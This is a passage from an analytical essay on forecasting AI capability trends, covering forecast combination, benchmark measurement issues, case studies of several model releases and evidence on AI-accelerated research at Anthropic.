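A recent-trend forecast and a structural forecast of ECI can't have fully independent errors. Both start from the same recent scores, and a structural forecast usually relies on past ECI gains to convert compute into capability. If the errors have a covariance C, the best weight becomes

w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the recent trend is 100% at one year and 14% at five. A forecaster who wrongly assumed independence and kept the 31% weight at five years would report an error of 16.6 points, but the real error would be 20.1, slightly larger than the structural forecast's error alone. At higher correlations, the formula can give the less accurate forecast a negative weight.

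Estimating the correlation from past errors often makes the combined forecast worse. Wang and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to include them, because the estimates were poor. Even a simple average is hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on many real data series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites Smith and Wallis's explanation that when the best weights are nearly equal, the error from estimating them can exceed the gain from using them.

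In the five-year example, equal weights would reduce accuracy only slightly. With independent errors, they raise the combination's error by 8%, from 16.6 points to 18.0. At one year, they raise it by 25%, from 3.6 points to 4.5, which is worse than using the recent trend alone. This fits the argument in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) that two sets of weights must differ a lot before the difference in accuracy is meaningful. The short-horizon weights deserve more effort because they make a larger proportional difference and can be checked against past errors, whereas ECI's record is too short for even one full test of a five-year forecast.

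Weighting can't remove a bias that both forecasts share. If both were 5 points too low last year, so was every weighted average of them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that combined forecasts often make similar errors several times in a row, and that correcting for this can improve accuracy more than combining the forecasts did. For example, if 40% of last year's error typically carries over, the forecaster should add 2 points to this year's forecast. Estimating that percentage takes many forecasts, and overlapping ones don't count as separate tests. Two five-year forecasts made a year apart share four years, so their errors will be similar whether or not the method has a lasting bias.

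### Unknown noise and a changed measure

The gain depends on q, which the forecaster has to estimate. One way is to subtract the trend from the changes between successive scores and see how each change correlates with the next. Measurement error creates a negative correlation, because a score that is too high makes one change look too large and the next too small. Lasting drift creates none. In the simple model with a fixed slope, the correlation is

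−1 / (2 + q)

The correlation is −0.48 if q is 0.1 and −0.33 if q is 1. With only 20 releases, its sampling error is about 0.2, so the data can't reliably distinguish the two values of q. The right response to a 4-point residual could be anything from 1.1 to 2.5 points. A forecaster can report that range or use Epoch's published intervals to estimate the noise separately. Those intervals don't cover errors missing from Epoch's statistical model, such as training to the test, and adding such errors lowers q.

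The ratio q can also change over time. Shephard lets it vary in a model of US inflation, so the forecast sometimes relies on a few recent quarters and sometimes on a much longer period. For AI, q would rise if measurement improved or if progress came in larger, less regular steps. But letting q vary means estimating even more from the same few releases.

A change in how the ECI is calculated can look like a change in AI. If Epoch multiplied every score by the same number, q and K would stay the same, because the signal and the noise would grow together. But a revision that affects only some models can distort the trend. Adding 3 points to new models but not to old ones looks like a level shift. Stretching the top of the scale by 10% turns a steady 15 points a year into 16.5, which looks like a small acceleration. Forecasters can avoid both errors by recalculating the old trend from the revised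 scores before they compute any residual. If the old models have no revised scores, forecasters should start a new series and widen the error range.

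## Reading a new release against the trend

The update formula multiplies the residual, which is the gap between the published score and the predicted score, so an error in either score makes the update wrong. Much of the work in reading a release is getting both scores right and looking for ordinary explanations of the gap.

### Write the prediction down first

A forecaster should write down the expected score before the release, along with the measure, the date and the typical error. Anyone who waits until the score is out can choose a trend line that makes it look ordinary or surprising.

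Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, made such a prediction on April 7, 2026, before METR had tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Donahue fitted a line to the combined benchmark scores and time horizons of 14 recent models, then extended it to Mythos Preview's score. The predicted time horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%. Donahue also published estimates from other curves, which ranged from 0.9 to 4.3 hours at 80%.

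The prediction has to name the exact index. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of ECI, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. Taking the slope from one index and the score from the other introduces an error of more than a point after six months, even if the two scales otherwise agree.

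Deciding in advance how large a gap would be interesting also helps. METR warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If horizons double every four months, 20% is about one month of progress. For ECI, the error sizes in the last section's simple example imply that residuals have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A forecaster who accepts those numbers should treat any score within 5 points of the prediction as on trend.

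### Compare like with like

The predicted and published scores are comparable only if they come from the same tasks, harness and reasoning effort. The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works on a problem before answering. Changing the harness or the reasoning effort can move a score by more than a year of progress does, as happened with GPT-6 Astra.

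Even a fair comparison shows only how much the model's score changed on that measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same improvement in AI capability, so claims that a model is a "big leap" or a "small increment" are hard to establish. This problem matters less when forecasting ECI itself than when forecasting research ability or economic value.

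### Check the ordinary explanations

One company can progress unusually fast without moving the frontier. Suppose its best model is 4.7 ECI points below the trend line for all companies, and its next model, two months later, lands on the line. The line rose 2.3 points in that time, so the company gained 7 points in two months, about as much as the line rises in six. But the best score across all companies is still what the trend predicted. Forecasters should calculate the residual against the line for all companies, and use a company's own line only for questions about that company.

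An unusually large training run can also push a score above the trend. By the rough conversion in the compute section, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12 ECI points, so using five times the normal training compute would add about 8 points, or seven months of progress. A company that does this can't do it again until its supply of chips catches up, so its next few models may improve less than usual.

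Release dates can also distort the apparent pace of progress, because companies finish models weeks or months before releasing them, and the delay varies. A constant delay would shift the trend line later without changing its slope. But suppose a company finishes two models six months apart, then holds the first back for four months and the second for one. The releases are three months apart, so six months of ordinary progress appear to have taken three.

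### Say what the next releases should show

After these checks, the forecaster can classify the release as on trend, a level shift or a possible trend break. One score can't distinguish a level shift from a break, so the classification needs to come with predictions that later models can contradict. For Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026 against a predicted 168, the predictions look like this:

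| Explanation | Next leading model, February 2027 | Next leading model, May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 171 | 175 |
| Unusually large training run | 174 | 175 |
| Level shift | 178 | 181 |
| Rate of progress has doubled | 181 | 188 |

The normal rate is 14 points a year. After a large training run, the score stays at 174 until the old trend line reaches it, a little over five months later. By May, the expected score is the same whether the cause was a large run or a measurement error. A five-year forecaster doesn't need to distinguish the two, because progress is back on the old trend line in both cases. The scores expected from a level shift and a doubled rate differ by only 3.5 points in February, which is too little to distinguish them using one model, but by 7 points in May.

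### DeepSeek-R1: a price cut on an existing curve

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results similar to those of OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people claimed at the time that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the saving was roughly what the trend predicted. The $6 million was DeepSeek's own figure for training V3, the model underlying R1. Amodei compared it with the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he gave only as "a few $10M's". If that means $30–50 million, Sonnet cost five to eight times as much to train as V3.

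Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote his essay in January 2025, so he expected an equally good model to be 3 to 4 times cheaper to train by then. DeepSeek-V3 was also worse than Sonnet, which he estimated was worth another factor of two. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have been about six to eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet.

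The fourfold rate is the weak point of the argument. With a threefold yearly decline, the same calculation gives an expected saving of about five- to sixfold, which would put V3 at or slightly ahead of the trend. With a tenfold decline, it gives 11- to 20-fold, which would put V3 well behind. DeepSeek's saving isn't a break from the trend at any of these rates. Amodei had an interest in the answer, because he headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but the argument relies on his word for little beyond Sonnet's cost.

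The market had also reacted to R1, the less important release. DeepSeek had published V3, which contained most of the engineering advances, about a month earlier. To make R1, it added a stage of reinforcement learning, which Amodei thought had probably been very cheap. Companies had only just begun to spend on that stage, so going from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought large gains, and several companies could catch up with o1 at the same time. He expected that to stop being possible as spending rose. He also suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, which they could not do with o1.

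Amodei predicted that companies would spend the savings from cheaper training on training better models. Epoch AI's chip figures fit his prediction. Purchases should have slowed if cheaper training meant that companies needed fewer chips, but the number of H100-equivalents they had bought tripled during 2025. That doesn't confirm his fourfold rate, but it shows how little one cheap model changed the forecast for compute.

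### GPT-5: on trend, but short of the fast case

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier described a fast case for that year, in which companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and models reached a time horizon of about 8 hours at 50% success. GPT-5 fell well short of that, with a time horizon of 3.4 hours (interval 1.9 to 6.8) on METR's revised task set, whose results Donahue lists.

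OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours on the same tasks. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. At those rates, GPT-5 would have a horizon of 3.0 or 3.6 hours. The fast case of 8 hours was above the trend, since it needed two doublings in less than four months.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. An on-trend result can justify a cut like this if it rules out scenarios that made up some of the original probability. For example, suppose scenarios with a combined probability of 12% all required a horizon near 8 hours by August and all led to automation by 2029. Ruling them out lowers the probability of automation by 2029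 to (25 − 12) / (100 − 12), or about 15%.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model. OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be small and cheap rather than the best model it could build. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which gives this some support. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's site that most of his update came from 2025 as a whole, and that the release only prompted him to write it up.

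He also thought that the faster growth in 2025 might have been a one-time jump with o3. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the date given to o3. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, with results far beyond expectations. From o1's release that same month to GPT-5's, horizons doubled about every 100 days. If o3 already had its 2-hour horizon in December, the doubling time from then to GPT-5 was about 300 days. The released version may have differed from the demonstrated one, so the actual doubling time could be anywhere between these two figures.

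Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. This table starts from GPT-5's results and compares that forecast with METR's measurements of three later models:

| Model | 50% horizon: forecast | Measured | 80% horizon: forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 4.9 hours | 60 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.7 hours | 5.9 hours | 64 minutes | 66 minutes |
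| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 7.1 hours | 12.0 hours | 80 minutes | 70 minutes |

Only one of the six measurements is far above the forecast, and its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. But *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling about every 110 days, while Greenblatt's forecast amounts to 4.4-fold growth a year. Part of the faster rate came from remeasuring earlier models after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

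People who thought GPT-5 was the start of a slowdown were therefore wrong. Greenblatt wasn't one of them, and he wrote in the same post that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate. Over those six months, his 170-day doubling time was probably too slow for the 50% horizon and about right, or slightly too fast, for the 80% horizon.

### Claude Mythos Preview: an ambitious test and a large gain

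Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its score on Anthropic's own index, AECI, represented about six months of progress. Anthropic estimated that the trend had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the new trend began. As Donahue notes, Anthropic warned that the error bars were large, that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, and that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

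Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates gave Mythos Preview an ECI of about 161, close to the existing trend, though Epoch had not yet published an official score. A reader pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's AECI scores to Epoch's scale, so it wasn't a separate measurement. The same data could produce both a rapid gain on AECI and an ECI score close to trend because AECI compares Anthropic's models with one another, while the ECI chart includes OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic had been behind on ECI, so part of its rapid gain could have been catching up.

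Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI was speeding up Anthropic's research enough to triple the rate of progress.

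Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up or a large training run. Greenblatt had estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd calculated that, because research also needs compute, this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far less than a tripling.

Todd then published tests that could show he was wrong. He asked whether the next one or two major releases would also be above the ECI trend, whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing at its faster rate, and whether Mythos Preview would reach a 6-hour horizon at 80% success. The 6-hour figure came from the past relationship between AECI and METR's results. He chose 80% because he expected the 50% horizon to be around 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, at 30 hours.

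METR measured Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The model therefore failed the 6-hour test, and Donahue's forecast of 2.7 hours was much closer. The result was still nearly twice what the trend predicted. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon had doubled about every 130 days, which predicts only 1 hour 37 minutes for April.

The gain from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes is 1.4 doublings. At 130 days per doubling, that is six months of progress in two months, the same acceleration that AECI had shown. Reaching 6 hours would have taken 2.4 doublings, or ten months of progress, so Todd's threshold required much faster progress than the claim he wanted to test. A better test would also have stated the on-trend result of 1.6 hours, so that readers knew how to interpret a score between 1.6 and 6 hours before METR published it.

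Measurement error is still a possible explanation, because METR's results are typically uncertain by a factor of two. Later releases gave mixed evidence. Claude Fable 5, which set the ECI record in June, was only 0.7 points above the trend line, so progress on the public index had not clearly accelerated.

In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had made its most dramatic claims, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. This is a fair objection to calling Mythos Preview unique. But a second company reaching the same level also makes a fluke less likely and suggests that the frontier had moved, so it is a poor reason to leave the model out of a forecast.

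The large-training-run explanation also looks less likely now. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's internal data ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration. Todd had said he couldn't exclude any of his explanations. A less careful forecaster who dropped Mythos Preview from the data as a one-off would have discarded one of the first public signs of that acceleration.

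### GPT-6 Astra: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a player has to work out. It scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also lets it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories instead of losing the oldest parts. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% after OpenAI changed those two settings.

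The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, so the models were tested under different conditions. TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake, according to its own article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

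The formula behind ECI can be used to estimate how much the mistake matters. ARC-AGI-3 has its own slope, but suppose it were 0.21, as for the original ARC-AGI. A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% would then mean about 14 points of capability, or one year of progress at the recent rate, while a rise from 7.8% to 99.9% would mean about 45 points, or more than three years.

No fixed correction can convert scores from one harness to the other. The two settings raised Sol's score by 25 percentage points and Astra's by 37, on different sets of games and from different starting points. They also changed how much reasoning effort affected the score. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on effort. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off and at most 99.9%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

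ARC Prize now publishes both Standard and Provider Adapter scores. The Standard scores are more useful for forecasting the trend, because ARC Prize collects them in the same way for every company. The Provider Adapter scores are more useful for judging what customers can do with Astra, because OpenAI's products, like the adapter, keep the model's reasoning and summarise long histories.

Astra's ECI score was close to the trend. The trend line that predicted 168 for Fable 5.2 in November gives about 165 for early September, and Astra scored 166, according to Lee's article. ARC Prize nevertheless saw a "step-function change", and its president, Greg Kamradt, made a similar statement on OpenAI's launch page. Both assessments can be right, because a model can improve enormously at learning unfamiliar games while its average over many benchmarks rises at the usual rate. ARC Prize did not claim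 that Astra was AGI, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

Epoch has since revised Astra's score to 169, about 4 points above the old trend line. A gap of that size is within the normal range, and part of it may come from the change in method. ARC-AGI-3 offers little evidence about whether the rate of progress has changed, because no later model can improve meaningfully on 99.9%. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini Neon. Only the Standard harness leaves room to compare such models with Astra.

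Dismissing Astra once the harness problem became known would also have been a mistake. Comparing its 99.9% with Sol's score was misleading, but under the same conditions as Sol, Astra still scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's score.

### Errors in the four cases

| Release | Trend prediction | Result | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | V3, its base model, 6–8 times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5–8 times cheaper | Treating an expected price fall as a break |
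| GPT-5 | 3.0–3.6 hours at 50% success | 3.4 hours | Treating the failure of a fast case as a slowdown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 hour 37 minutes at 80% success | 3 hours 6 minutes | Wrongly discounting a release because it missed a very high target |
| GPT-6 Astra | ECI of about 165 | 166 at launch | Comparing scores from different harnesses |

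## Deciding whether the trend itself has changed

A single release can't show whether the rate of progress has changed, but a run of releases can. The usual test fits two descriptions to the same scores. One is a straight line, and the other allows a break at some date t₀:

score = a + b·t + d·S + c·S·(t − t₀)

S is 0 before t₀ and 1 afterwards, so d is the size of any level shift and c is the change in the yearly rate. If c is zero, there was no trend break.

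The version with a break always fits past scores at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises a curve for each of them:

BIC = n · ln(average squared error) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores, k is the number of adjustable numbers, and a lower BIC is better. With 20 releases, the three extra numbers (c, d and t₀) have to cut the average squared error by 36% before the curve with a break has the lower BIC. Forecasters can instead run a hindcast with both curves.

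Neither test can find a break immediately. Suppose again that a leading model comes out every three months with a measurement error of 2 points, and that the old rate was 14 ECI points a year, estimated from two years of releases. In this table, a new rate counts as detectable if it is at least two standard errors above the old one, counting the error in both estimates.

| Time since the break | Releases | Standard error of the new rate | Lowest rate that stands out |
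|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 5.7 points a year | 26 points a year |
| 1 year | 5 | 2.5 points a year | 20 points a year |
| 2 years | 9 | 1.0 point a year | 17 points a year |

A doubling of the rate could show up within six months, but a 50% increase, to 21 points a year, would take about a year to show up. Real capability also drifts around its trend, so both changes take longer to detect in practice.

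### The acceleration of 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend using four measures: ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks; and another it built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What happens to the rate of progress |
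|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump to a new constant rate, with a level shift |
| Line with at most one bend, chosen by BIC | Changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
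| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a definite date |

The hindcast began with a short record, ending in June 2024 for ECI. The researchers fitted the curves to that record, predicted all the later scores and measured the errors. Then they added one observation and repeated this until they ran out of data. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit, because the data covered too short a period to test much longer forecasts.

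Progress on ECI, time horizons and mathematics had clearly sped up. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted all three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so 2024 brought both a level shift and a trend break. The data can't isolate the cause because, within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, using more compute on each answer and training models to write out their reasoning.

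Progress on WeirdML had not sped up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't concentrated on training for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

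A more serious limitation for a five-year forecast is that the study's six-month test can barely distinguish the separate lines from curves with a steadily rising rate, several of which did nearly as well on individual measures. For example, a steady rate of 14 points a year and a rate that starts at 14 and rises by 3 every year produce results less than half a point apart after six months. After five years, the gap is 37.5 points. The hindcast is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether the rate has been constant since.

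The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch's researchers fitted it only to early data, but they added it to their list of candidates in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

### Breaks that come from the data

Most charts of AI progress include only models that set a record. If the best score doesn't move for nine months, the chart has no points for those months, and a line fitted to it gives the stall little weight. Luck also inflates records. If four equally capable models come out together, each with a measurement error of 2 points, the best of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average. A field with more competitors will therefore set slightly higher records even if no model is better.

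More frequent releases can look like faster progress too. Suppose capability inside companies rises steadily by 14 points a year, and a chart shows the best released model on each day. With a release every six months, the chart trails internal capability by 3.5 points on average, because the latest model is on average three months old. Monthly releases cut that gap to 0.6 points. The chart therefore rises by about 3 extra points when the schedule changes, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

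Epoch AI repeated its analysis with four versions of each series: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and straight lines drawn between successive records. The last version removes the effect of the release schedule. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

The choice of starting date matters as well. METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons gave three doubling times:

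| First year of data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Two months later, METR lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the fastest of these rates is probably somewhat too high. The pattern could reflect growth that keeps accelerating or a single increase in the growth rate in 2024. A single increase would produce it because the series that begin in 2019 and 2023 include slow years as well as fast ones, and the earlier a series begins, the more slow years it includes.

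A forecaster can make a break in the trend look much bigger by choosing its date. Anthropic's estimates of its acceleration at Claude Mythos Preview varied widely for this reason. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article from 2026, gives the AECI slopes behind those estimates. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure covers only two months, so an error of 2 points in the last score would change it by about 12 points a year.

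Testing many possible break dates also produces false alarms. If chance creates an apparent break 5% of the time at any one date, a forecaster who runs ten independent tests has a 40% chance of finding at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The safest date to test is one chosen for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the arrival of a new training method.

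### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The claim that progress sped up again after October 2025 rests mainly on evidence about one company, Anthropic. METR's staff examined internal data there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

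METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models continued the faster trend, so a single jump at Mythos Preview no longer fits the scores. A forecaster who saw only the public models could still argue, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, that there had been one jump and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given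 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models.

A jump followed by a smaller change in slope still fits quite well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump and a slope change, and got a slope 1.63 times the old one. If the old rate was about 15 AECI points a year, the new rate would be roughly 25 points a year instead of 29. The refit is informal. dprkay thinks that METR is probably right about the current rate, but that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

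METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The assumption affects the estimate because only a few tasks are hard enough to separate the newest models, so spacing those tasks differently can stretch or compress the recent part of the scale.

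The old rate is uncertain too. METR warned that Anthropic's progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the company's normal rate was 18 points a year, a current rate of 29 is only 1.6 times as fast.

METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Overall progress may also speed up by less than individual productivity, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still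 wait weeks for the training run. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

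The episode suggests that public information is some months out of date. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

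### Whether the frontier has sped up too

A forecast of the best ECI score depends on the rate for the whole industry, and the case for a new break in that rate is weaker. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at about 15 points a year, almost exactly on trend. Extending the period to Claude Fable 5.2 in November raises the rate to about 19, or 1.4 times Epoch's figure. That increase depends heavily on one model, and by the calculation at the start of this section, a rate of 19 would not quite stand out after a year.

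The two indices may also differ because they measure different skills. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more programming and other long tasks that a model does by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's scale. He would therefore watch AECI for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also found that public models were improving rapidly on skills relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* adds that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

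In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's trend may differ from the frontier's simply because Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. When the frontier sped up in 2024, nearly all of the acceleration came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, as is visible in Epoch's public scores. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but instead each company has sped up once.

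This explanation accounts for the timing better than AI assistance does, since METR itself thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. It fits the unreleased models of 2026 less well, because they were still on the faster trend line after Anthropic had caught up. Once Anthropic leads, its rate of improvement becomes the frontier's, so if Anthropic keeps improving twice as fast as it used to, the frontier will speed up whatever the reason.

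### Spending or AI assistance

According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much came from AI. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Both can be right, because training compute is only one input. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, run more experiments or bought more training tasks. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. The two explanations also overlap, because when a company spends more on running its own models as research assistants, the extra progress comes from both the spending and the AI.

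Some of these inputs can't keep growing at their recent pace. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, the value of the text that models produced for a researcher at the 90th percentile of use doubled in five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. At that rate, it would pass $1 million a day within about eight months.

The cause matters little to a forecast for next spring but a great deal to one for 2031. The table assumes that the frontier either keeps rising by 14 ECI points a year or speeds up to 28.

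| Cause of the acceleration | Rate of progress at the frontier | Five-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was catching up | 14 points a year | 70 points |
| Inputs grow faster for two more years | 28 points a year for two years, then 14 | 98 points |
| AI assistance, with no further speed-up | 28 points a year | 140 points |

If better AI keeps making research faster, the gain would be even larger. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. A gain of 140 points is far above the range of 22 to 108 derived from the short ECI record, so a forecaster who accepts the third explanation has to abandon that range as well as its midpoint.

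### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The largest published revision came from the AI Futures Project. In its August update, the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's report that the factor was now about 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7 to a baseline of 1.

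They published their new forecasts on November 10, five days after METR's report. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Now all of them expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason, and they got dates for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

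| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at the recent rate |
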